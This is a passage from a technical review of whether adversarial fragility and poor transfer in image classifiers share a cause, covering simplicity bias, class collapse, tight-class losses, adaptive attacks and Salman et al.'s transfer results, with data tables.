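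In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer, going beyond specially built datasets. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it is a major cause of fragility for deeper networks and ordinary photographs.

### How relying on one feature makes a network fragile

Suppose an attacker must change any of the 50 features by at least g to reverse what it indicates. A network that uses one feature fails after a change of l2 length g. A classifier that takes a majority vote of all 50 fails only when at least 25 have changed, which requires an l2 length of √25 · g, or 5g. (In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the fragile classifier was the one that combined thousands of weak features.)

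The attacks that Shah and colleagues computed fit this account. They looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on many inputs. On the dataset with 49 complex features, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the simple feature, and on the image dataset, 99.3% fell on the digit. Different networks had nearly the same weak point, which would explain why a perturbation designed for one often fools another.

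How much the extra features help depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change all 50 numbers by g at once, so the vote is no more robust than a single feature unless the added features are harder to reverse. Most of the robustness results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use l-infinity limits.

Networks trained adversarially on these datasets became somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones. Ensembles of separately trained networks ignored them too. If the same happens with photographs, simplicity bias cannot easily explain why adversarially trained networks often transfer better.

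### How small weights can erase subclasses

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) connects simplicity bias to the loss of within-class variation. The paper studies supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images with the same label together and pushes those of different classes apart. In its example, the classes are dogs and cats, and the subclasses are fluffy and non-fluffy animals. The paper defines class collapse as the case where no linear classifier on the features of new images can predict the subclass better than chance.

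The loss alone does not force this. Every solution that minimises it gives all training images of a class identical features, but some of these solutions still separate fluffy from non-fluffy animals in new images. When inputs have far more dimensions than there are training images, a model can respond to fluffiness and use each training image's random noise to cancel that response. New images have different noise, so the cancellation fails and the features still differ between fluffy and non-fluffy animals.

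That cancellation takes extra weight. Xue and colleagues prove that, among the solutions that minimise the loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores fluffiness completely. The proof makes several assumptions:

- the model is linear, and its features and noise lie in directions at right angles
- the training set contains every combination of class, subclass and background equally often
- the subclass feature averages zero over the data (without this condition, collapse is only approximate)

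Applying this theorem to real training is a conjecture, because Xue and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training, and in their simulations it later loses that feature.

A ResNet-18 behaved similarly. Xue and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 broad groups, then fitted a linear classifier for the 100 original classes. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not fall. The curve resembles the one that Cui and colleagues attributed to over-compression.

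The early rise complicates the proposal, because the subclass differences were evidently easy enough for the network to learn. The network later loses them, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks never learn the harder features. "Simplicity bias" therefore covers two processes, and a remedy for one might not help with the other.

Adding an unsupervised contrastive loss, similar to the one Cui and colleagues used, recovered much of the lost accuracy. The table also includes results for a version of CIFAR-100 with a random bit added to each image, a signal that is easy to learn but irrelevant.

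| Loss | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | With random bit, 100 classes | With random bit, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 26.11% | 28.13% | 61.10% |
| Unsupervised | Not reported | 34.11% | 52.32% |
| Both, weighted 80% to supervised | 41.37% | 35.72% | 63.94% |

On the version with the random bit, the combined loss gave the best results for both the groups and the finer classes, so keeping subclass differences does not have to reduce source accuracy. These experiments do not measure adversarial robustness.

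### Whether fragile features help other training methods

If the fragile features are shortcuts that suit one training method, they should be less useful to other methods. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), using robust and non-robust datasets modelled on those of Ilyas and colleagues. Each image in the non-robust dataset is a random picture with a faint perturbation, and only the perturbation matches the image's label.

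They trained networks on each dataset with four methods. One was ordinary supervised training, and the others learn without labels:

- contrastive learning matches altered versions of the same image
- masked-image modelling fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion training removes added noise

They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and tested it on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves after training on the original images.

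| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, a supervised network does slightly better with the non-robust features than with the robust ones, but the other three methods keep only 31% to 51% of their usual accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and are not truly useful.

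The comparison puts the non-robust features at a disadvantage. Methods that learn without labels have nothing to indicate that the faint perturbation matters, and most of each image is unrelated to its label. Their low accuracy may mean only that they learned the visible picture instead of the perturbation.

Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by generating non-robust images from random noise, so that no misleading picture was present, and using a contrastive network to choose the patterns. Contrastive training on these CIFAR-10 images reached 60.0% accuracy. Supervised training reached only 18.7% even though it had the labels, and guessing would give 10%. Patterns chosen by the other two methods, masked-image modelling and diffusion, led to low accuracy under every training method. Even when the same method learned from them, accuracy was only 22.2% for masked-image modelling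 and 31.1% for diffusion.

An attack's effect also depends on which training objective it targets. One classifier labelled 78.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced this only to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. But an attack that only pushed the features away from their original values reduced it to 33.2%, so an attack can do substantial damage without targeting the classification loss.

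These results support one part of the proposal, that features can be both fragile and narrowly useful. But they come from changing the training method while keeping the same classes, so they do not show that the features would fail on a new target task.

### Why robust features alone are not enough

If vulnerability came only from fragile features in the data, removing those features should make a network robust. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks with the three label-free methods on robust CIFAR-10 images and measuring their accuracy under AutoAttack, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

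| Training images | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% |
| Robust, made with a supervised network | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% |
| Robust, made with a contrastive network | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% |

Robust images gave almost no protection with any of these methods. The evidence on supervised training is less clear. Li and colleagues first reported 3.65% accuracy under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5, far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with a weaker attack. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues raised their figure to 18.93%, close to that of Ilyas and colleagues. They also found that this accuracy depends heavily on data augmentation. It was 8.24% without any and 19.49% with random flips and crops.

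The original result for supervised training mostly holds but does not extend to the other methods. Li and colleagues infer that some vulnerability comes from the model and its training. The filter may also have left some fragile patterns in the images, and a network that never saw such patterns in training has not learned to ignore them in ordinary test images. Better features in the training data therefore do not guarantee robustness.

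### What counts as an easy feature

The proposal needs a definition of "easy" that applies to both costs, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that studies of generalisation call a feature a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on data like the training set, while studies of robustness use the word for features that are easy to attack. Under the second definition, the claim that relying on shortcuts makes a model easy to attack is circular.

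The definitions of simplicity also differ. Shah and colleagues measure it by the number of pieces in a decision boundary, and Xue and colleagues by the size of the weights. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* treats a network as simpler if it responds more to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail. A faint, noise-like pattern that a linear classifier can detect is simple by the first definition but complex by the third.

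How easily a network learns a feature also depends on what it has already learned. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), ResNet-18 networks learned to tell dogs from cats in a dataset where the animals' colour was a misleading clue. A network trained from scratch relied more on colour, while one already trained on ImageNet relied more on the animal itself.

Which rule a model learns also depends on the amount of data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. This description consists of a rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to state and is right 95% of the time, while another takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the first rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the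 second rule gives a shorter description once there are more than about 3,500 examples. If both rules are always right, the shorter rule gives the shorter description however much data there is.

This account fits Shah and colleagues' main result, in which all the features predicted the label perfectly. It fits less well with their finding that networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though the training set was large enough for networks to learn the complex features when the simple one was missing. Either networks need even more data to switch to the complex features, or gradient descent does not reliably find the shortest description.

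### Attempts to make networks use more features

If simplicity bias reduces both robustness and transferability, a training change that makes a network use more features should improve both. Yunis (2026) tried several such changes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. The first is to train a series of networks on the same data, preventing each one from using the three strongest directions in every weight matrix of the earlier networks.

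Yunis applied this to the dataset that joins digits to vehicles. The first network relied entirely on the digits. Later networks had error rates of 60% or more when automobiles and trucks were swapped, so they were using the vehicles. But their error on ordinary test images also rose, because the vehicles are harder to classify than the digits.

On ImageNet, blocking directions did little, probably because the later networks learned the same features in a different arrangement. Yunis then added a penalty for treating pairs of images as similar when an earlier network had also done so. These networks were trained on small ImageNet images, and the table shows how well their fixed features transferred to CIFAR-100.

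| Source of the features | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Several networks trained independently | 29.8% |
| Several networks with blocked directions | 30.4% |
| Several networks with the similarity penalty | 35.7% |

The 5.9-point gain over independent networks suggests that ordinary training misses features that would help on a new task. But the gain comes from combining several networks, so it does not show that one network can learn all these features. The penalty did not improve language modelling, and Yunis did not measure robust accuracy.

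*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* comes closer to testing robustness. It varies the strength of the bias in CLIP networks, which learn from images paired with text, and then fine-tunes them on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-50, making the activation functions smoother strengthened the bias. Standard accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.7%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes, rose from 90.2% to 92.3%. But accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks fell from 41.2% to 26.6%.

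Networks with a weaker bias were therefore more robust but less accurate on the new images, whereas the proposal predicts that both should improve. But CIFAR-10.1 has the same labels as CIFAR-10, so this result doesn't test transfer to a new task. The attack was also probably weak, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have close to zero accuracy under attack at this budget. Smoother activations may have made the attack more effective by giving it more useful gradients.

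Neither experiment measured both robustness and transfer to a new task, so the proposal's main prediction appears to be untested. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared existing networks on both source and target tasks. Those that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable when a linear classifier reused their features. But this comparison does not show what would happen if training made a network use more features.

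Finer labels might be a better test of this view. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data with k clusters divided between two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length √d. They prove that gradient descent makes each neuron learn roughly the average of several centres, although a network with a separate neuron for each cluster would be much more robust.

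Adding up k cluster centres gives a weight vector of length √(kd). An input at one centre has a dot product of d with this vector, so it is about d/√(kd) = √(d/k) from the decision boundary. If its cluster has a separate neuron, the distance is about √d. With 100 clusters, separate neurons can therefore withstand perturbations roughly ten times as large.

Training the network to identify the individual clusters produces the more robust solution. These finer labels would also preserve the subclass differences that Xue and colleagues' network lost, so they could plausibly improve transfer too. But even if they improved both robustness and transfer, simplicity bias would not necessarily be the cause of both costs. In this model, the network is fragile because it blends all the features, not because it relies on the easiest one.

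## The view that the two costs have separate causes

Fragility and poor transfer may be separate problems that happen to occur in the same networks. The standard explanation for fragility is that a network uses too many features, while the one for poor transfer is that it keeps too few. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a network is fragile because it uses thousands of weak patterns that it should ignore. Kornblith and colleagues attribute poor transfer to features that leave out differences the source labels don't require.

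Kornblith and colleagues also found a more literal sign of "too few" in the share of penultimate-layer outputs that were non-zero for a typical image. The share was 92.8% with plain softmax cross-entropy, but below 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error, the three losses with the worst average transfer.

### How one objective can produce both costs

The two explanations are compatible because they concern different patterns. Suppose the earlier task, with one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones, also has a feature for size. This feature is +1 for large things and −1 for small ones, and it is unrelated to the source label. The target task is to predict size, and the attacker can again change every feature by up to 0.06.

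| What the network keeps | Source accuracy | Robust accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | 99.95% | under 1% | 50% |
| Strong and weak features, and size | 99.95% | under 1% | 100% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Strong feature and size | 95% | 95% | 100% |

The first two rows score equally well, and above the rest, on an objective that counts only source accuracy. This objective rewards using the weak features, which makes the network fragile. It doesn't reward keeping size, so any slight pressure towards tighter classes or smaller weights is enough to remove it. Dropping the weak features restores robustness but leaves target accuracy at chance. The network transfers well if it keeps size, but it remains fragile if it also keeps the weak features.

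The two costs therefore share a cause only in the weak sense that both come from an objective that measures only how well the network predicts source labels. But the same could be true of any property that the objective doesn't measure. Calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, is one example. Kornblith and colleagues tuned their losses for accuracy and found no clear relationship between accuracy and calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.016 with label smoothing to 0.090 with the logit penalty, although the two losses differed by only 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy.

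A common cause in the strong sense would be a single mechanism inside the network, such as over-compression or reliance on easy features, that reduces both robustness and transferability. If such a mechanism exists, reversing it should improve both together, which doesn't follow from a common cause in the weak sense. The example doesn't rule out such a mechanism in real networks, but it shows that a shared objective isn't evidence for one.

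### Why tight classes need not be robust

Class tightness is known to affect transfer, which makes it the natural candidate for a shared mechanism. But robustness also depends on how far an image's features move when the image changes, and R² and the measures of neural collapse describe only where the features of unmodified images lie.

Suppose a network with ten classes has fully collapsed, with class points at distance 1 from the overall average. Any two class points are then 1.49 apart, and the boundary between them is about 0.75 from each. An attacker can change the image by up to 0.5 in l2 distance. Although the classes are perfectly tight in either case, the attack fails if the features never move more than 1.4 times as far as the image, because they cannot reach the boundary, and it succeeds if they can move twice as far toward the boundary.

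Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied how adversarial attacks affect collapsed networks. They trained a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough to fit all the training images. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and TRADES with β = 6, mostly at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and ran each experiment three times. They measured collapse on the training images with and without perturbations.

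In the ordinary networks, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly affected the clusters, but adversarial perturbations destroyed them. When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by their true labels, they found neither tight classes nor evenly spaced averages.

The pattern partly returned when Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by the label the network had assigned. The average features of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the original point for that class, although their lengths varied. The class points are about 96 degrees apart on CIFAR-10, so a perturbation too small for people to notice had moved the features from one class point to near another. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. The attack did not require it, since it aimed only to raise the loss on the correct class.

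They also ran an attack that pushed every training image towards the next class in the list. It succeeded on every image, and the new class averages again had nearly equal angles between them. The attack succeeded even though collapse is strongest on training images, so collapse alone gives little protection.

### Robust networks with tight and loose classes

Adversarially trained networks collapsed too. By the end of training, they labelled every training image correctly, with or without a perturbation. The original and perturbed images clustered around the same class points, but the clusters were broader than in ordinary networks, and broader for perturbed images than for the originals. As Su and colleagues increased the maximum perturbation used in training from 2/255 to 8/255, images perturbed by 8/255 came steadily closer to collapse.

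Networks trained with TRADES also fitted the training data, but they collapsed much less than networks trained with adversarial training. Their collapse measures, which fall as collapse increases, were about ten times as high, and their class averages did not approach equal spacing. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require collapse.

With the ordinary ImageNet networks described earlier, this gives all four combinations:

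| Network | Classes on training images | Robust to small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained until collapse | Tight | No |
| Adversarially trained until collapse | Tight, with somewhat more variation | Yes |
| Trained with TRADES | Much looser | Yes |
| Ordinary ImageNet network with softmax | Loose | No |

These results weaken the idea that robust training improves transfer by preserving within-class variation. Adversarially trained networks preserved some variation but still collapsed. If variation were the main reason robust features transfer well, TRADES networks should transfer considerably better than adversarially trained networks of similar robustness. Su and colleagues did not measure transfer, so this prediction remains open.

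A weaker form of the idea could still be true, because transfer depends on new images. On test images, none of the networks collapsed, and the robust ones were further from collapse than the ordinary ones. Robust training may therefore preserve useful variation on new images even when the training images form tight clusters. But some of this extra variation could reflect errors, since the robust networks were right on less than 40% of perturbed test images.

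### What happened when researchers tightened the classes

Comparing training methods cannot isolate the effect of tightness, because the methods also differ in other ways. Experiments that change tightness directly would be better evidence, but several that seem to link tightness to robustness either tested something else or used weak attacks.

As described earlier, Kornblith and colleagues report small robustness gains on altered versions of ImageNet. Accuracy on sketches, for example, rose from 21.8% with softmax to 24.8% with cosine softmax. But the gains did not grow steadily as classes became tighter. Squared error, which produces the tightest classes, reached only 22.4% on sketches and did slightly worse than softmax on artistic renderings.

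These tests measure robustness to a change in the kind of image and include no adversarial attacks, so they do not show whether tight classes raise or lower robust accuracy.

Papyan and colleagues used an attack, DeepFool, to support their claim that collapse improves robustness. For each test image, they divided the length of the smallest perturbation DeepFool found by the length of the image. From the point where training error reached zero to the end of training, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few pairings of network and dataset probably account for most of the average gain.

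Papyan and colleagues did not vary tightness separately. Collapse and the DeepFool measure both increased during training, and many other properties of the networks may have increased too. DeepFool is also a weak test, so the networks may have become harder for it to fool without becoming more robust. Even a real gain would be consistent with Su and colleagues' finding, because a network can become slightly less fragile and still fail completely against attacks of the usual size.

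Kothapalli's review also lists adversarial robustness among the benefits of tight, well-separated classes. One of its examples is a method by Cisse and colleagues that constrains the weights of every hidden layer. This limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, so the resulting robustness need not come from tight classes in the penultimate layer.

### A loss designed to make classes tight and robust

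Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, tightened the classes deliberately. They argued that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and that packing the features of each class closely together would make better use of the examples available. Their loss is

L = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

Here z is the network's features for an image and μ_y is a fixed point for its class. The points are chosen before training, at equal distances from the origin and with the widest possible angles between them. The network assigns each image to the nearest point.

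The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 under 50-step projected gradient descent. They trained adversarially with either targeted attacks, which push the model toward one particular wrong class, or untargeted attacks, which push it toward any wrong class.

| Training | Loss | Standard accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
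| Ordinary | Fixed points | 92.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial, targeted | Softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial, targeted | Fixed points | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | Softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | Fixed points | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

Without adversarial training, the new loss appeared to raise robust accuracy by 21 points and hardly changed standard accuracy. Randomly placed class points also worked, at 18.4%, so tightness seemed to help even without optimal spacing.

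*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned this result. It re-tested the loss along with other proposed defences and found that the network's scores were very unlike an ordinary classifier's, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200.

The design produces gaps of this size. Pang and colleagues placed the class points at distance 10 from the origin, so with ten classes the squared distance between any two is about 222. If each class's score is minus the squared distance to its point, an image at its own class point scores 0 for that class and about −222 for each of the others. Softmax turns −222 into a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, which rounds to zero in single precision, so projected gradient descent can stall as it does on other very confident networks.

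Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. A simpler attack ignored the scores and pulled the features directly towards the point for each wrong class in turn. At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), it reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. By design, this attack produces the cluster leaping that Su and colleagues later observed.

The re-evaluation states that the original study had not tested attacks adapted to its loss, but Pang and colleagues do describe such attacks, including one that moves the features towards the point for a chosen wrong class. An important difference may be that the later attack tried every wrong class. In one of their own tests, Pang and colleagues had already found that accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then to 37% as they made an attack that needs no gradients more thorough, with no clear sign that it had stopped falling.

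The re-evaluation's starting accuracy of 24% matches that of the network without adversarial training, so the gains from combining the two methods have not been tested against the stronger attack. One of these gains looks doubtful because the original attack may have stalled. When its budget was doubled from the level used in training, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0% for the adversarially trained softmax network, but only from 53.5% to 45.1% for the version with fixed points.

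### A newer attempt with separate features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, suggest that ordinary features vary within a class in directions that contribute nothing to classification, and that adversarial perturbations exploit those directions. If so, reducing this variation would improve robustness but harm transfer.

The argument has a gap, because variation in feature directions that the source classifier does not use could matter to a later task without making that classifier any more fragile. The final layer of an ordinary classifier is linear, so an attacker can change its answer only by moving the features in a direction that affects its scores.

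Their method assigns an equal block of features to each class and penalises activity outside the block for the correct class:

L = (1/|O_y|) Σ h_j², summed over the features j in O_y

Here h_j is the value of feature j and O_y is the set of features outside the block for class y. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features. The penalty discourages the other 507 but does not restrict variation within the five.

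Samanta and colleagues prove that a change in the features must exceed a certain length to alter the prediction. The proof does not limit how far a small change in the image can move the features, so it does not establish robustness to small changes in the image.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy under random noise and under a single-step gradient attack. Under projected gradient descent with 20 steps, the network did about as well as one without the penalty. The method helped most with a different problem, wrong training labels. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, it raised accuracy from 52.7% to 74.2%.

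Researchers are still trying the general approach. *3D-ANC* (2025) spaces class centres evenly to make 3D shape-recognition networks more robust. In the image-classifier experiments, however, tighter classes alone gave no robustness against the strongest attacks. Those experiments also do not show that tighter classes make networks more fragile, because the softmax networks had almost no robust accuracy to lose.

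### Where in the network each problem arises

The choice of loss function mainly changes the late layers, and fine-tuning removes most of that choice's effect on transfer. If fragility builds up throughout the network, a change confined to the late layers cannot cause most of it or remove it.

Suppose a network has 16 blocks and each can amplify the worst small change in its input by a factor of 1.4. Together they can amplify it by a factor of about 218. The last four blocks account for a factor of only 3.8, so if they stopped amplifying, the first 12 would still amplify the change by a factor of 57.

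Su and colleagues' measurements at different depths seem at first to contradict this view. In the early layers of ordinary networks, perturbed images formed clusters as tight as those of the originals. A classifier that assigned each image to the class with the nearest average in an early layer was right on about 40% of the perturbed images, while the full network was right on none. The damage appeared only in later layers, which the choice of loss also affects.

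But Su and colleagues designed the perturbations to fool the whole network, not the early-layer classifier. That classifier's robust accuracy is probably below 40%, because an attack aimed at it directly would likely fool it more often. The early layers may also pass on small errors that later layers amplify until they change the answer, so the fragility could begin before the layer where the measurements first detect it.

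Results from fine-tuning give another reason to separate the two effects. The advantage that Salman and colleagues found for adversarially trained networks broadly survives fine-tuning, unlike the differences between losses. Adversarial training must therefore change something more lasting than the tightness of the final features. This is good evidence against late-layer tightness as the shared mechanism, but a shared mechanism could still act in earlier layers.

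### An experiment to separate the causes

The necessary experiment would vary tightness and the training budget independently, then measure robust accuracy and transfer in the same networks. Each of these studies did only part of it. Kornblith and colleagues changed tightness and measured transfer, but did not attack the networks. Su and colleagues changed the training budget and measured tightness and robustness, but not transfer. Pang and colleagues combined two losses with adversarial training, but did not measure transfer either.

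A researcher could do this with cosine softmax, whose temperature τ controls tightness. Four temperatures from 0.01 to 0.08 and four l2 budgets, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, give 16 combinations, or 48 networks with three runs of each. Because adversarial training also changes tightness, the researcher would have to measure R² in every network and adjust the temperature until networks with different budgets had matching R². They would also need to measure R² on test images, since tightness on training images can be misleading.

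The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Tighter classes at the same budget | Larger budget at the same tightness |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness causes both costs | Transfer and robust accuracy fall | Little change in either |
| Tightness harms transfer but improves robustness | Transfer falls, robust accuracy rises | Robust accuracy may also rise |
| Tightness harms only transfer | Transfer falls, robust accuracy stays the same | Robust accuracy rises |

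Su and colleagues' results count against the first explanation, because adversarially trained networks were robust despite their tight classes. The other two are harder to tell apart without strong attacks, since tight classes can make gradient-based attacks fail even when a network isn't robust. The tests should include AutoAttack and an attack that pulls the features directly towards other classes.

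Temperatures from 0.04 to 0.08 would be especially informative. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same over that range in ordinary training, so a change in robust accuracy could not be a by-product of a change in ImageNet accuracy. The target tasks should include some close to ImageNet, such as pet breeds, and some further away, such as car models.

The experiment would test only one possible shared cause. Robustness and transfer might still both depend on which patterns the network learns, even if tightness affects only transfer. To test this, researchers would have to change which patterns it learns, for example by using the finer labels suggested earlier.

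## Whether adversarially trained networks transfer better, and why

If adversarially trained networks transferred better to most targets, robustness and transferability would probably have something in common. Much of the evidence for better transfer comes from Salman and colleagues, but their detailed results show that the advantage depends heavily on the resolution of the target images and on the training budget.

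### The comparison on 12 target tasks

Salman and colleagues used four ImageNet architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each normally and adversarially, with l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 for the adversarial training. For each target task, they picked the best architecture and, for robust networks, the best budget, then measured accuracy again with new random seeds.

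The table gives fixed-feature accuracy. The last column, calculated from their detailed results, shows the gain when the widest network is left out.

| Target | Best robust | Best ordinary | Gain, points | Gain without the widest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | +21.1 | +20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | +14.2 | +13.9 |
| Cars | 51.35% | 44.54% | +6.8 | +2.7 |
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | +5.7 | +3.1 |
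| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.80% | 56.02% | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.54% | 90.01% | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Birds | 50.75% | 48.40% | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 85.16% | 82.87% | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Pets | 92.08% | 91.92% | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 70.38% | 70.32% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Fine-tuning reduced the advantage of robust networks. Their largest gain was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 (89.2% versus 86.2% for ordinary networks), and no other gain exceeded 1.4 points. Ordinary networks scored slightly higher on Flowers and Pets, but the differences were not statistically significant.

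Robust networks also made better starting points for object detection, which draws a box around each object, and instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. On every task, the best robust ResNet-50 beat the ordinary ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues used. A slightly different ordinary ResNet-50, for which the detection software's settings had been tuned, did marginally better on one detection benchmark.

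### A doubtful baseline

The widest network needs separate treatment because its ordinarily trained version looks abnormal. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food. Yet a perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture at this size, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level out of 255.

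Training with such a small budget is almost the same as ordinary training, and the network's ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. In the other three architectures, the same step changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. The jump, which Salman and colleagues do not explain, therefore probably reflects a peculiarity of one ordinarily trained network rather than a benefit of robustness.

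Without the widest network, the average gain on the ten targets other than CIFAR falls from 2.7 points to 0.8. Even that figure is biased towards the robust networks, because the best of nine budgets could be picked for each architecture. Results for neighbouring budgets can differ by about two points with no clear trend. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy on Food was 65.4%, 63.6% and 66.0% at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. These effects are far too small to explain the CIFAR gains.

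Salman and colleagues report that wider robust networks transfer steadily better, while ordinary networks level off or get worse. On CIFAR-100, the three widths of ResNet-50, from narrowest to widest, scored 79.4%, 80.6% and 81.1% when trained with a budget of 3, and 57.9%, 60.1% and 57.7% with ordinary training. But with a budget of 0.01, which is close to ordinary training, they scored 60.1%, 59.5% and 72.9%. The last doubling of width added 13.4 points there, so the apparent decline in ordinary networks may come from the one odd baseline, the widest network's 57.7%.

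### Accuracy and robustness as separate influences

Salman and colleagues suggest that source accuracy and robustness each help transfer when the other is held fixed. Adversarial training increases robustness but lowers source accuracy, so it could improve or worsen transfer overall.

To test the claim about accuracy, they held the budget at 3 and fine-tuned six other architectures. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with it, from 96.0% to 98.7%. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these networks, compared with 79% among the ordinary versions. The rule that better ImageNet networks transfer better therefore still holds among networks trained with the same budget.

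The same experiment gives much weaker support for the part about robustness. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust version of every architecture did better than the ordinary one. On the other five targets (Caltech-101, Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets), the ordinary version did better in 29 of 30 comparisons.

These pairs differ in ImageNet accuracy as well as robustness, so they do not test robustness alone. An ordinary ResNet-18 and the widest network trained with a budget of 3 are more closely matched, since both score about 69.7% on ImageNet. With fixed features, the robust network did better on seven of the 12 targets and worse on five. It led by 19.6 points on CIFAR-10 but trailed by 5.6 on Birds and 6.2 on Textures. Robustness at equal source accuracy therefore seems to help some tasks and harm others, although the two networks also differ greatly in size, which probably helps the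 robust one.

### The effect of image resolution

Researchers enlarge CIFAR images to fit an ImageNet network. To test whether this explains the large gains, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every target dataset to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, keeping the labels and source networks the same. The table compares fixed-feature transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from one adversarially trained with a budget of 3.

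| Target | Original images: ordinary | Original images: robust | Shrunk images: ordinary | Shrunk images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 87.43% | 56.55% | 78.86% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 86.49% | 66.65% | 78.31% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 40.34% | 13.16% | 24.19% |
| Birds | 48.35% | 37.10% | 13.85% | 22.98% |

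This robust network beat the ordinary one on only three of the 12 targets with the original images (Aircraft and the two CIFAR datasets), but on all 12 with shrunk images. Shrinking the images lowered the ordinary network's score on Pets by 37 points and the robust network's by 13.

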